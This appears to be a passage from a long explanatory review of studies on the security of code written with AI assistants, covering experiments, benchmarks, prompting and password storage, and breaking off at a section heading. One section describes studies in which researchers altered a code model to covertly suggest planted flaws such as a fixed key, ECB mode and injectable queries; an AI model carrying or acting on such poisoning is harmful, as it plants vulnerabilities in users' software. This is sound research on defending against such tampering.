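More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code in this experiment, but the paper gives two sizes for the effect. An increase of one standard deviation in experience, about five years, multiplies the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43 according to the text and by 1.23 according to the table of regression results. Both figures are statistically significant.

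The table's figure is probably right. The text's figure comes with a predicted success rate of 30 per cent for someone with average experience, but participants avoided about 41 per cent of the flaws, which fits the table's model much better. Even on the larger estimate, experience leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained, as the correlation between years of experience and the score was only 0.2.

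### What people without AI use instead

Control groups in these experiments could search the web. Many of the freelancers in the Gemini experiment, for instance, used official documentation (90 of 159) or Stack Overflow (84), a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The experiments therefore compare code written with an assistant and the web to code written with the web alone, which also contains insecure code.

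Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code copied from Stack Overflow. They found such code in 15.4 per cent of the apps, and 97.9 per cent of those, nearly 200,000 apps, had at least one insecure snippet. *Evaluating the Impact of ChatGPT on Exercises of a Software Security Course* (2023) cites this result alongside a small comparison in which seven of 15 people fixed a known vulnerability after an ordinary web search, but only three of 15 did so with a chatbot built on OWASP's security guidance.

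Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) surveyed 295 Android developers and then had 54 write code in a lab. According to Jost and colleagues' summary of the results, people who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. But Jost and colleagues also cite a password storage experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues in which copying code improved security, presumably because someone who copies a good example gets details right that they would otherwise miss.

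An assistant can therefore look harmless because the control group copies flaws from other sources. It can also look harmful if it keeps people from reading documentation that would have warned them. A company couldn't learn from either result how the assistant compares with careful work from good sources.

In *Which is a better programming assistant?*, a 2023 user study, people with ChatGPT scored higher than people with Stack Overflow on algorithm tasks (38.7 against 5.0) and on tasks that used a library (56.2 against 27.4), but lower on debugging (65.9 against 84.2). These scores measure general code quality, not security.

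Working without AI has since become unusual. Only one of the 159 freelancers reported using no AI tools in their normal work, and 34 of the 47 control participants with working code would have liked an AI's help. Control participants like these have just had a familiar tool taken away, so they may work less well than people who never relied on one.

### Newer comparisons

Two comparisons from 2026 include vibe coding, in which developers describe what they want and leave nearly all the code to the AI. In one of them, *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026), automated scans flagged about 10 per cent more vulnerabilities in AI-assisted code than in handwritten code, and 22 per cent more in vibe-coded programs (p < 0.05). The scans found very little in the handwritten programs, so 22 per cent more might be only a few extra warnings, and warnings can be false alarms. Participants finished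 about 27 per cent faster with vibe coding than by hand.

*SWE-chat* (2026) covers developers' real work with coding agents. The study ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after every commit (a saved set of changes) and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that a person and an agent wrote together and 0.12 for commits by people alone.

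The small gap between joint work and human work fits the experiments with older assistants. The large gap for vibe coding suggests that a developer's involvement matters, but nobody assigned these developers to a way of working. People may choose vibe coding for quick prototypes, where they care less about security, or for web code, where a scanner has more rules to apply.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 44 professional Java developers and found no significant difference in security when the developers used Copilot with GPT-4o.

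### Why the results differ

Reviews haven't found a single direction either. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks, with results that depended on the prompt, the task and the developer's expertise. The main experiments on security differ in nearly every respect:

| Experiment | Model | People | Tasks | Security with the assistant |
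|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | codex-davinci-002 | 47 | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Probably worse, clearest for encryption |
| Sandoval and colleagues | code-cushman-001 | 58 | One C program | Within the 10% margin on one of two measures |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot (Codex) | 25 | Two C programs | No clear difference |
| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free and paid | 159 | One Python web application | Slightly better, not significant |
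| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot (GPT-4o) | 44 | Two Java tasks | No clear difference |

Newer models may have helped the freelancers who used Gemini, but the model can't be the whole explanation, because Perry and Sandoval got different results with OpenAI models from the same period. Their tasks also differed in how much harm one bad suggestion could do. In the Stanford encryption task, a single suggestion, such as a trivial cipher, could make the whole answer insecure. In the shopping list program, the assistant could add or prevent a few flaws among 20 without changing the average much.

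Egli and Balebako found a similar pattern when five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.1, each attempted 13 exercises 60 times in late 2025. Security warnings varied more by exercise than by model, and the human solutions seemed to have the same kinds of error. This is tentative because there were few warnings in total, but it fits the Gemini experiment, where the assistant's effect varied greatly between kinds of flaw. Gemini helped a lot with password storage but hardly at all with request forgery, so the result of an experiment on only one of these flaws would have depended on which one it tested.

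Egli and Balebako argue that a fair comparison between people and models needs the same instructions and software environment for both. In their own trial, they took the human solutions from public websites, including the top of a competition leaderboard, and every one ran correctly. Only 2,615 of the models' 3,900 planned attempts gave a correct answer. Comparing the two would be unfair because only the human solutions had been selected for success. Researchers also need to plan for failed attempts, since only working code goes on to a security check.

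The method of finding flaws can also change the result. Asare and colleagues tried the scanner CodeQL on sample answers with known vulnerabilities. It missed all of them, although it worked on its own example code. If they had relied on it, both groups' code might have appeared to have no vulnerabilities.

Most participants also knew that security mattered. Perry, Asare, Jost and Mousavi all told them so, while Sandoval and colleagues told recruits that their study was about how a language model affects writing code. Yardim and colleagues found that explicit security instructions can steer developers who use AI towards secure results, so the experiments probably understate how many flaws people accept in everyday work. It is harder to tell whether the reminder also shrinks the gap between the groups with and without an assistant, since both received it.

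### When no difference was found

Chance explains some of the disagreement, because the smaller experiments could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Egli and Balebako think samples in this field are probably too small in general. Replications of the Copilot experiment would need many times more than 18 working answers to settle the question for harder tasks.

The Gemini experiment also found no significant difference, but it is more informative because its results make a large harm unlikely and are consistent with a substantial benefit. For free Gemini, the odds ratio for avoiding a flaw was 1.31, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.88 to 1.93. Given the control group's average of 1.8 out of 5, that interval corresponds to a score between about 1.7 and 2.6. For paid Gemini, the interval before the correction for multiple comparisons corresponds to a score between about 1.9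 and 2.8.

The Gemini results also fit poorly with the Stanford experiment, whose interval for the pooled odds ratio (0.28 to 1.02) barely overlaps with the one for free Gemini and doesn't overlap with the one for paid Gemini. The two scores measure different things, but a gap this wide suggests that the assistant's effect differed between the experiments. The model improved and the task changed at the same time, so the experiments can't show which was responsible. To separate the two, researchers would have to give an old and a new assistant to different people working on the same task.

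## What developers ask for and what the assistant leaves out

A flaw often begins when a developer describes what the code should do but not what it should prevent. The assistant usually handles the unstated part with a default, such as the most common way to write that kind of code or a library's preset options.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, removed code from real software with known vulnerabilities and had coding agents rewrite it from descriptions that never mentioned security. In one task, the agent had to write the part of a Java application that imports an uploaded archive. According to the description, each file in the archive should be "parsed as YAML into a mapping" (YAML is a text format for structured data). The library offers an ordinary loader and a safe one:

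```java
new Yaml().load(text)                        // ordinary
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)   // safe
```

The ordinary loader creates an object of any Java class named in the file, so an attacker who uploads a crafted file can make the application create unintended objects and sometimes run code. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, chose the ordinary loader and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader for the same task, although the task description gave them no reason to.

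Some libraries make an insecure default less likely. Web applications often recognise a logged-in user by a signed token, and the code that checks the token should accept only one particular signature algorithm. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write this check in several languages. In Go, 73 per cent of the working answers accepted algorithms they should have rejected, compared with 4 per cent in Python. The Python library cannot decode a token unless the code names an algorithm, so nearly every Python answer named one.

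### How often the output is insecure

The best-known figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, who tested an early GitHub Copilot. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable, according to the summary in Andročec's *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). The programs came from 89 scenarios built around the most dangerous weaknesses on MITRE's list, so the figure does not describe ordinary code. The Copilot model tested is also long out of date.

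Studies from 2026 measured different things. Wu and Santos de Moura both ran the generated code and attacked it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) counted the warnings two static scanners gave on first drafts by four Claude models. Veracode, which sells security products, tested 11 new models for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*.

| Measurement | Tasks | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
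| Wu and colleagues | 450, from one function to a whole module | Code that works and withstands every attack tried | 16% to 25% of tasks (best: Claude Fable 5) |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | 119 single functions | Code that works but fails an attack | 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of answers from the newest flagships |
| Surikov | 26 Python prompts | First drafts with no scanner warning | 31% (Haiku 4.5) to 54% (Opus 4.8) |
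| Veracode | 80 | Code that passes a security check | About 50% to 68% (best: GPT-5.5) |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both attack-based measurements. On the short functions, 13 per cent of its answers worked but were insecure, compared with 64 per cent on the tasks from real software. Wu and colleagues deliberately picked hard cases, and each task was built from a vulnerability that human developers had introduced. Several models also reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. Neither percentage is an estimate for everyday work, but the gap between them shows that a single rate of insecure output means little without a description of the tasks.

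The agents were much better at some kinds of security than others. Across the six models, 34 per cent of attempts at memory-safety tasks worked and withstood the attacks, compared with 18 per cent for access control. The figure was 2 per cent for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker couldn't reach directly, and under 1 per cent for information exposure.

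Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a defence is general good practice or depends on the particular application. A careful programmer checks that data fits into a block of memory whatever the program is for. But a description of a program's functions doesn't include which fields of a customer record are private, or which addresses a server should refuse to contact. A good engineer might ask about these rules, but the agents couldn't because the researchers had switched off the tools for consulting a human. The lowest scores therefore partly measure how agents cope without anyone to tell them the rules.

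### Whether newer models have improved

Newer models write more secure code on the same tests, but the gains are uneven, and some releases did worse than their predecessors. The best evidence comes from Santos de Moura and colleagues, who gave the same 119 tasks to three successive releases from each of seven companies, with 100 answers per task. They did not test Anthropic's models.

OpenAI's flagship models improved the most. The share of their answers that worked but were insecure fell from about 30 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024 to about 10 per cent for GPT-5 in 2025, and was 13 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Google's share fell only slightly, from about 31 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This understates Google's progress, because far more of the newer model's code works (94 per cent, up from 69). Developers mostly throw away code that doesn't work,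 so the share of *working* code that is insecure matters more to them. For Google's models, that share fell from about 44 per cent to 30 per cent.

Some flaws hardly changed. Nearly every model still wrote code that logs users' text without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. A few new flaws came with more capable features. When asked for a text search, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for the exact text. The newest ones wrote code that treats the search term as a regular expression, a kind of search pattern, so an attacker can enter one that ties up the server for a very long time.

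Surikov found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 produced a first draft without scanner warnings 35 per cent of the time, down from 47 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. The comparison rests on only 26 prompts, though Surikov ran each one 20 times per model.

Veracode says that its average pass rate, 56 per cent across more than 100 models, has not changed in four years. An average over so many models can stay flat even while the flagship models improve. Six of the 11 new models passed only 50 to 53 per cent of the time.

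### Knowing about a risk and not mentioning it

Developers could make up for insecure defaults by asking for security, but they rarely do. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026. Fourteen of them then did a coding task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing whether to add a feature for updating user profiles, start a new project or fix a bug that mixed up different users' uploads.

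None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, including people who had described the relevant kinds of flaw earlier in the same session. (One passage in the paper has 12 of the 14 leaving security out, but the abstract and several other passages say that all of them did. Twelve is also the number who later missed the flaws, which may explain the slip.)

Two people each caught a problem that the task description hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the profile code took the user's ID from the incoming request, so anyone could edit another user's profile by sending that user's ID. She had about two years' experience, less than several people who missed flaws. The other finished his task and then asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Its answer mentioned attacks that flood a server with requests, which he said he hadn't thought of.

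The exact proportions mean little because there were 14 participants and they had nothing at stake. One said he was satisfied with code he wouldn't have accepted in his job. But the interview had just been about security, which should have made participants more likely to mention it. Mousavi and colleagues found much the same in a larger experiment, where two of 44 developers considered security in their prompts.

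Bappy and colleagues blame the tools, because prompt boxes encourage people to describe what the code should do and leave security for the review. But they had no comparison group working without AI, and programmers were leaving security out long before they had AI assistants.

### Password storage before assistants

In a 2017 experiment, Naiakshina and colleagues gave 20 students up to a working day to write the registration code for a university's social network. The researchers told half of the students to store passwords securely. The other half thought the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use.

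None of the participants without the instruction stored passwords securely. Of the ten who had it, seven hashed the passwords and four reached 6 points on a 7-point scale. Code earned points for hashing and salting, for a long enough hash and salt, for a random salt, and for repeating the computation to slow down guessing. Six points meant good industry practice at the time. The seventh required a function that also uses a lot of memory, which makes guessing on specialised hardware more expensive.

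Lack of skill can't fully explain the zeros. During a pilot round, some students who hadn't been given the instruction finished the task, saw questions about password storage in the final questionnaire, and then went back and secured their code.

Students often said they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company, so Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues hired freelance developers online for *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). Paid work for a client was evidently not enough to make people think of security. Only 15 of the 43 freelancers used a salt, according to Sophos News (2019). Yardim and colleagues report that the freelancers' first submissions in that study scored an average of 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one.

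### Password storage with assistants

Yardim and colleagues repeated the task once ChatGPT had become common. They randomly assigned people to four groups. One got no extra instruction, one had to use an AI tool of their choice, one was told "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", and one got both instructions. The groups that didn't have to use AI were still allowed to.

The 21 students worked in a lab between August and November 2023, and only eight produced a working program. Four of the five students given both instructions hashed the password, compared with two of the five given only the AI instruction and one of the six given only the security instruction. No one given neither instruction did. The last two groups mostly failed to store any data, so their results are weak evidence of how they would have treated a password.

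Some students saw security advice but did not follow it. One asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and got several suggestions, including bcrypt. The student adopted all of them except bcrypt, and later explained that secure storage would have been part of the job at a company. Another student said the task did not appear to require security.

The 80 freelancers, tested between February and June 2024, give a much clearer comparison because nearly all of them finished. The researchers sent a follow-up request for secure storage to anyone who submitted passwords in a readable form, including Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

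| Instruction | Readable passwords at first (of 20) | First score (of 7) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store securely | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

One sentence about security made far more difference than the instruction to use AI. Both groups given the sentence scored significantly higher at first than both groups without it. The gap between 1.3 and 0.3 was not significant, and it arose because four people in one group hashed passwords, compared with two in the other.

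People also overestimated how much they would have done for security unprompted. Of the 40 freelancers given the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it, but in the two groups that didn't receive it, six of 40 hashed the password at first.

Of the 41 people who received the follow-up request, 35 sent in a new version. The other six kept their Base64, and several believed it was secure or counted as encryption.

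Yardim and colleagues also conclude that using AI improved security when people had the right instructions. In the group given the security instruction and told to use AI, the 13 who used it averaged 4.6 points on their first submission, according to the published table, and the seven who didn't averaged 0.9. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, and six of them also submitted readable passwords, so they may have read the task less carefully. In the group given only the security instruction, people could choose whether to use AI, and the averages were much closer, at 4.2 with AI and 3.7 without.

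Freelancers without instructions scored higher than their 2019 predecessors (1.3 against 0.4), which Yardim and colleagues attribute partly to AI. But three of the four people who produced that 1.3 reported using no AI. The two studies also recruited on different platforms five years apart, and bcrypt may just have become more familiar.

The studies' shared finding is more convincing. Most people, with or without an assistant, stored readable passwords until somebody asked them not to. That instruction now also influences the assistant, because some participants pasted it into their prompts and others reworded it.

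### When the secure library won't load

Even developers who ask for security can end up asking for less of it as they work. In the student study, ChatGPT gave two people with both instructions a good first answer, suggesting bcrypt. Java doesn't include bcrypt, so they had to add an outside library and had trouble doing so.

One of them then wrote, "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password". ChatGPT answered with SHA-256, a fast hash function that comes with Java, but left out the salt that its bcrypt answer had included. The student used the code and scored 2 points. The other student had earlier asked how to hash a password with a random salt, and then asked whether that was possible in pure Java. ChatGPT gave this student SHA-256 with a salt, and the student scored 5 points.

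Neither version slows down a thief who guesses passwords, so the 5 is too high. Java includes a better option, PBKDF2, which repeats the hash many times to slow down guessing. A third student in the same group got PBKDF2 from ChatGPT and used it without adding a library.

In both conversations, the assistant suggested secure code by default, then moved to something weaker when the students asked follow-up questions to get past an error message. Yardim and colleagues conclude from the screen recordings that the change happened because the students had trouble importing libraries, not because they doubted whether the task allowed libraries. The less secure code ran immediately, so no further error alerted the students to the loss of security.

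### Adding security to the prompt

If developers forget to ask for security, a company could put a standard request in every prompt. To test how well that works, Andročec wrote descriptions of 100 web applications and had two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, each build every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. These included parameterised queries, bcrypt or a similar function for passwords, protection against cross-site request forgery and secure session cookies.

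He ran the same scanners on all 400 applications:

| | Without the paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| High-severity findings in the application's own code (total) | 103 | 54 |
| Outside packages per application | About 3 | About 6 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages (total) | 198 | 344 |

The paragraph cut the findings by about a third with both agents. Most of the improvement came from fewer basic configuration problems, such as missing security headers, weak cookie settings and error messages that reveal too much. The effect seemed smaller in more complex applications, though the data don't establish that. Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit any of the findings, so the drop in high-severity findings is encouraging but doesn't prove that the number of real vulnerabilities halved.

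Package warnings rose because the agents installed more packages to meet the requirements. The warnings found only in the second set of applications all came from three packages, including bcrypt. The problem was in the tools that these packages use to compile themselves during installation, and visitors to a website may never be able to reach such a flaw. Twelve applications that used only equivalent packages without those tools had no high-severity package warnings, while 67 that used at least one package with them averaged about five. Naming a suitable package in the prompt might avoid most of the warnings, but Andročec hasn't tested that.

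The agents also took the requirements too literally. When the prompt included the paragraph, they added a package for logins or sessions to 36 of 38 applications whose descriptions involved no users or accounts, compared with 17 of 38 when the prompt left the paragraph out. A developer who pastes in a long list of protections can therefore get unwanted features and more code to check.

A much shorter request also helped on the harder tasks. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 25 to 46 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22 to 38 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21 to 38 per cent for GLM-5.3. Functional correctness hardly changed, so the models could already write safer code but did not do so by default. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only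 one percentage point.

Earlier results were less consistent. According to Andročec's review, Kharma and colleagues found that security prompts changed which flaws appeared but did not significantly reduce their number, and a general security reminder in the BaxBench benchmark helped only models that reason before answering.

Even with the extra sentence, more than half of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' experiment ended without secure, working code. The three models that improved reached about 50 per cent on memory safety, file paths and loading untrusted data, as in the YAML example, but stayed near zero on information exposure and server-side request forgery. An agent can't learn from a general reminder which customer details are private or which addresses are off limits, so a developer who wants those protections has to spell out the rules.

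## What happens when the suggestion is insecure by design

In an experiment with an ordinary assistant, researchers don't control which suggestions people see, so they can't tell from the finished programs alone how often people reject a flawed one. Suppose a fifth of the programs contain a certain flaw. That could happen if the assistant suggested the flaw to everyone and a fifth of them kept it, or if it suggested the flaw to only a fifth of them and they all kept it.

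Some researchers therefore alter an assistant so that it suggests a particular piece of insecure code, give it to people who don't know about the change, and count how many keep the code. A newer model might suggest the flaw less often, but the results go out of date more slowly than most in this field because they measure what people do when the flaw is suggested.

### Thirty professionals and two altered tools

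*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 professional developers from three companies. They had ten years of programming experience on average, and 12 of them worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten used a generator, which returned a whole piece of code in response to a written request. Another ten used a completion tool, which suggested the next bit of code as they typed. The last ten had no AI tool and mostly searched the web. Despite the paper's title, both tools ran not on ChatGPT but on an altered version of CodeGen 6.1B, a small open model that was already modest when the study came out. The researchers did not tell participants about the alteration or the real purpose of the study.

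For the first of three Python tasks, encrypting social security numbers, the researchers planted two flaws. One was a fixed, random-looking key written into the program, which anyone who can read the program can use to decrypt the data. The other was ECB, a mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and an attacker can spot repetitions without the key.

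The second task was a database search, and the suggested query was open to SQL injection. The third was to look up a domain name's IP address. The suggested code passed the name to the operating system's command shell, so an attacker could add a second command after it.

This table shows how many people's code had each flaw, with the number who got it from the tool's suggestion in brackets:

| Flaw | No tool | Completion tool (of 10) | Generator (of 10) |
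|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 (4) | 10 (9) |
| ECB mode | 1 of 9 | 3 (3) | 8 (8) |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 (3) | 9 (9) |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 (3) | 7 (7) |

Depending on the flaw, 70 to 100 per cent of the generator users ended up with vulnerable code, and 33 of their 34 flaws came from the suggestions. (One person without a tool did not finish the encryption task.)

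Oh and colleagues report a significant difference between the three groups (p < 0.0005), but they tested all 118 results in the table as if each came from a different person. Comparing people instead gives weaker but still reasonable evidence. Seven of the ten generator users had all four flaws, compared with one of the nine people who finished everything without a tool (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02).

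The command injection results may also undercount vulnerable answers in the generator group. In one answer that the researchers counted as secure, the user had added a filter that rejected any domain name containing a vertical bar or a percent sign. The code still passed every other name to the shell, and on many systems a semicolon is enough to start a second command. Counting that answer as vulnerable would raise the group's total from seven to eight and lower the p-value for the comparison with no tool from about 0.07 to 0.02.

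### Accepted flaws and added flaws

The SQL task shows why a high acceptance rate doesn't have to mean that a suggestion did much harm. Nine of the ten generator users accepted the injectable query, but nine of the ten people without a tool wrote an injectable query themselves. The remaining person said the code had become secure by accident, after several changes to get rid of errors. (The paper's text and table disagree about which participant this was.)

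On the other tasks, people without a tool did much better, apparently because of safe examples and defaults rather than greater care. Four of them found the same web page on encryption, whose example happened to use a random key and a secure mode. The eight whose address lookups were safe all used a Python function that avoids the command shell by default, and they never considered turning the shell on.

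Their code was secure because their sources and the library's defaults were. Copying is only as risky as the code people copy.

A generator that suggested secure code might therefore have helped the developers who accepted the planted flaws. Oh and colleagues could not test this because they had no group with an unaltered generator. Their comparison measures the combined effect of having a generator and getting insecure code from it.

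### Checking a whole answer or a short completion

The two tools also gave people different things to check. In outline, the same insecure encryption could arrive in either of these forms:

```python
# Completion: the developer types "cipher = AES.new(key, "
# and the tool offers the rest of the line
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)

# Generator: the developer asks for encryption and gets all of this
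def encrypt(text):
    key = b"7bd378093dce12fe"
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
    return cipher.encrypt(pad(text.encode(), 16))
```

With the completion, the developer has only one choice to judge, on a line they are already writing, and they have also had to decide where the key comes from. The generator sets the key, the mode and the padding, and because the function works, the developer can use it without thinking about any of them.

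Most generator users wrote a short request such as "Generate AES encryption", skimmed the logic of the answer and ran it. Four of them weren't confident that they understood their code, but submitted it after checking that the output was what the task required. All ten generator users rated the address task "very easy".

One participant noticed on her second task that she had opened the generator before thinking about the problem herself. She wrote the address lookup without it, explaining that otherwise "I'd end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to go", and her lookup was secure. On the encryption task, she had replaced the suggested code's ECB mode with a secure one but kept its fixed key, which was also insecure.

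The experiment doesn't establish that short suggestions are safer because people check them better. The completion tool could suggest little in an empty file, so most people in that group began by searching the web. Five pasted in code they found, and the tool made no suggestions for code pasted in whole. Three others read code on a web page and typed it out, usually ignoring the suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write.

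Many of the planted completions therefore never appeared or were never considered. Flaws also came from the web, and 11 of the 24 flaws in the completion group did not come from the tool. A fair test of the two forms would have to show everyone the same flaw and log each time they saw it.

People did accept bad completions when they were stuck. One of the security specialists had chosen a secure encryption mode, but while he was fixing an unrelated error, the tool suggested ECB and he accepted it. He also accepted the fixed key after an error about key length, saying, "I wasn't up for figuring out the key length". Students in the password experiment by Yardim and colleagues similarly gave up bcrypt when its library would not load.

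### What people mean by trusting the code

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, about 90 per cent of them students, though most had done some paid programming. Half said they trusted completion tools "often" or "always", compared with 12 per cent for generators. In the laboratory, however, generator users accepted far more of the planted code than completion users did, so being sceptical of a tool may do little to protect developers from its insecure suggestions.

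The survey can't show this directly because its respondents did not take part in the lab study. The trust ratings are also hard to compare because the most popular "completion tool" by far was IntelliSense, an editor feature that mainly lists functions already available in the program or its libraries. People had good reason to trust it more than a language model.

Of the 140 people who explained why they distrusted code generators, 112 said the code was wrong or did not do what they needed. Only three people in the whole survey mentioned security as a reason for distrust. Most, then, doubted that the code would run properly. A successful test would settle that doubt, and the planted code passed such tests.

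One laboratory participant rejected the generator's code on two of the three tasks, saying he was not sure the tool was reliable. He added that he would happily have used its code if he had known that it worked, so his rejections may not reflect good security judgement.

### Warnings, reminders and guidelines

Nobody warned the developers in that experiment, but in 2025 Naiakshina and colleagues tested whether warnings and other interventions could make people reject a flaw planted in a manipulated ChatGPT's suggestions. They gave 76 freelancers a password storage task in four conditions. In three of these, an assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested MD5, a fast and outdated hash function. The interventions were prompts to consider security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published password guidelines from OWASP and NIST.

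All three interventions improved participants' awareness of security. Bappy and colleagues report that the prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code, and that participants often trusted the MD5 suggestion and failed to check it properly. Of the participants the researchers told that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32 per cent still accepted a weak implementation. They believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

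The 32 per cent figure probably represents six people, since each of the four conditions had 19 participants if they were equal in size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for six out of 19 is about 15 to 54 per cent, so it is safer to say that a substantial minority ignored the warning than that one in three did.

The 32 per cent also doesn't measure how well the warning worked. If 80 per cent of people would accept MD5 without a warning, a warning that brings this down to 32 per cent prevents most of the harm. If only 35 per cent would, the same warning does almost nothing.

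### Why people kept the insecure code

People who keep insecure code may not notice the flaw, may not understand it, or may know about it and leave it in. Most of the generator users who ran the code, saw the right output and submitted it did not notice the flaw. They focused on whether the program worked, and nothing in its behaviour pointed to a security problem.

Some developers would have missed the flaws even if they had looked harder. In their survey, Oh and colleagues asked people to identify the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code, each with a security flaw. Only 44 of the 238 respondents found the flaw in the encryption code, 98 found the one in the handling of a key, and 20 found both. They knew there was something to find, so most of their mistakes probably came from a lack of knowledge.

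The freelancers who kept MD5 after a warning had the same problem. The researchers had pointed out the flaw, so they can't have overlooked it, and they weren't knowingly accepting a risk if they believed the code was secure. An MD5 hash looks scrambled, which may be all that some developers expect of secure storage. About half of the 80 freelancers Yardim and colleagues studied had some misconception about storing passwords. Automation bias may also have made people more willing to follow the assistant than the warning.

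A few laboratory participants knew better. One generator user, a security specialist, recognised that a fixed key was a bad idea and tried to make a random one from the current time. After running into errors and running short of time, this participant went back to the suggested key and also kept the suggested ECB mode. Another specialist, who had also accepted ECB, said he was too rushed to make sure his code was secure. Both seem to have cared about security. The first had repeatedly asked the generator for safer code and had fixed the SQL flaw, but put finishing the encryption task ahead of making its key secure.

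Participants gave these explanations in interviews after the tasks, when the researchers' questions had already drawn attention to security. Someone who had never noticed a flaw might prefer to say there was no time to fix it. Still, the differences between the explanations affect which interventions can help. A reminder to consider security may be enough for a developer who knows the secure method but hasn't thought about it. A developer who believes MD5 is secure needs to learn why it isn't and what to use instead, which a good guideline can explain. Neither a reminder nor a guideline helps much if a developer understands the problem but can't get the secure version to run before a deadline.

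### How often this would happen at work

Experiments with planted flaws measure how likely people are to keep a flaw once the assistant has suggested it. The number of flaws in real programs depends just as much on how often assistants suggest them, which these experiments don't measure.

When Yardim and colleagues let 80 freelancers choose their own tools in 2024, only three of the final submissions used MD5, and two of those three people had used ChatGPT. MD5 was much more common in the 2019 password experiment, which involved no AI. Ten of its 43 freelancers chose it, according to MacSurfer's *Study shows programmers will take the easy way out*. A developer who accepts MD5 from an assistant today might therefore have found it in an old tutorial a few years ago.

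The acceptance rates also depend on which flaws the researchers plant. Oh and colleagues chose mistakes that earlier studies had found to be common and planted each one in code that ran normally. People would probably reject a suggestion more often if it had an obvious flaw, such as printing a password on the screen.

The altered tools also looked trustworthy. The laboratory participants worked in Visual Studio Code, which most of them already used often, with an add-on that the researchers had published in Microsoft's official marketplace. The freelancers' assistant resembled a product that many of them knew. In both experiments, people could reasonably assume that the tool was as reliable as the ones they were used to. Of the survey respondents who answered a question about deliberate tampering with coding assistants, 92 per cent did not know about it. High acceptance rates in these conditions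 show that people rely on a familiar kind of tool, not that they are careless with any code they see.

Participants may also have felt they were supposed to use a tool the researchers had given them. They could have accepted more suggestions than they would have from a tool they had picked themselves, though an employer that requires a particular assistant might create the same pressure.

The tasks were also artificial. The laboratory participants earned $12 for work unrelated to their jobs, and only 17 of the 30 often used Python. Oh and colleagues asked them to imagine they were responsible for a real application, but acknowledge that the participants may have paid less attention to security than they would at work.

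Research on password storage suggests that making developers believe a task is real affects the security of their code far less than telling them security is important. Yardim and colleagues cite a replication by Danilova and colleagues in which developers wrote equally secure code whether they thought they were working for a company or taking part in a study. In an experiment by Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), only two of the 20 participants who were not told that security was important attempted a secure solution.

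However, none of that work tested how people respond to a warning about an assistant's code. Someone who ignores a warning during a study might take it more seriously if their own customers' passwords were at stake. In a company, coworkers may also review the code, and scanners can find some of these flaws automatically. In their study, Oh and colleagues deliberately left out those safeguards to test the developer as the last line of defence, so their results show how much insecure code would reach the other checks, not how much would reach users.

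## Why plausible code escapes scrutiny

Developers who inspect a suggestion before accepting it can still let a flaw through. Some can't tell flawed code from sound code, while others can but want a lot of evidence before they object. These problems have different remedies, and psychologists can measure them separately. Psychologists have also studied how people supervise automation for decades, and much of that research is in aviation, where similar mistakes occur.

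### Errors of omission and commission

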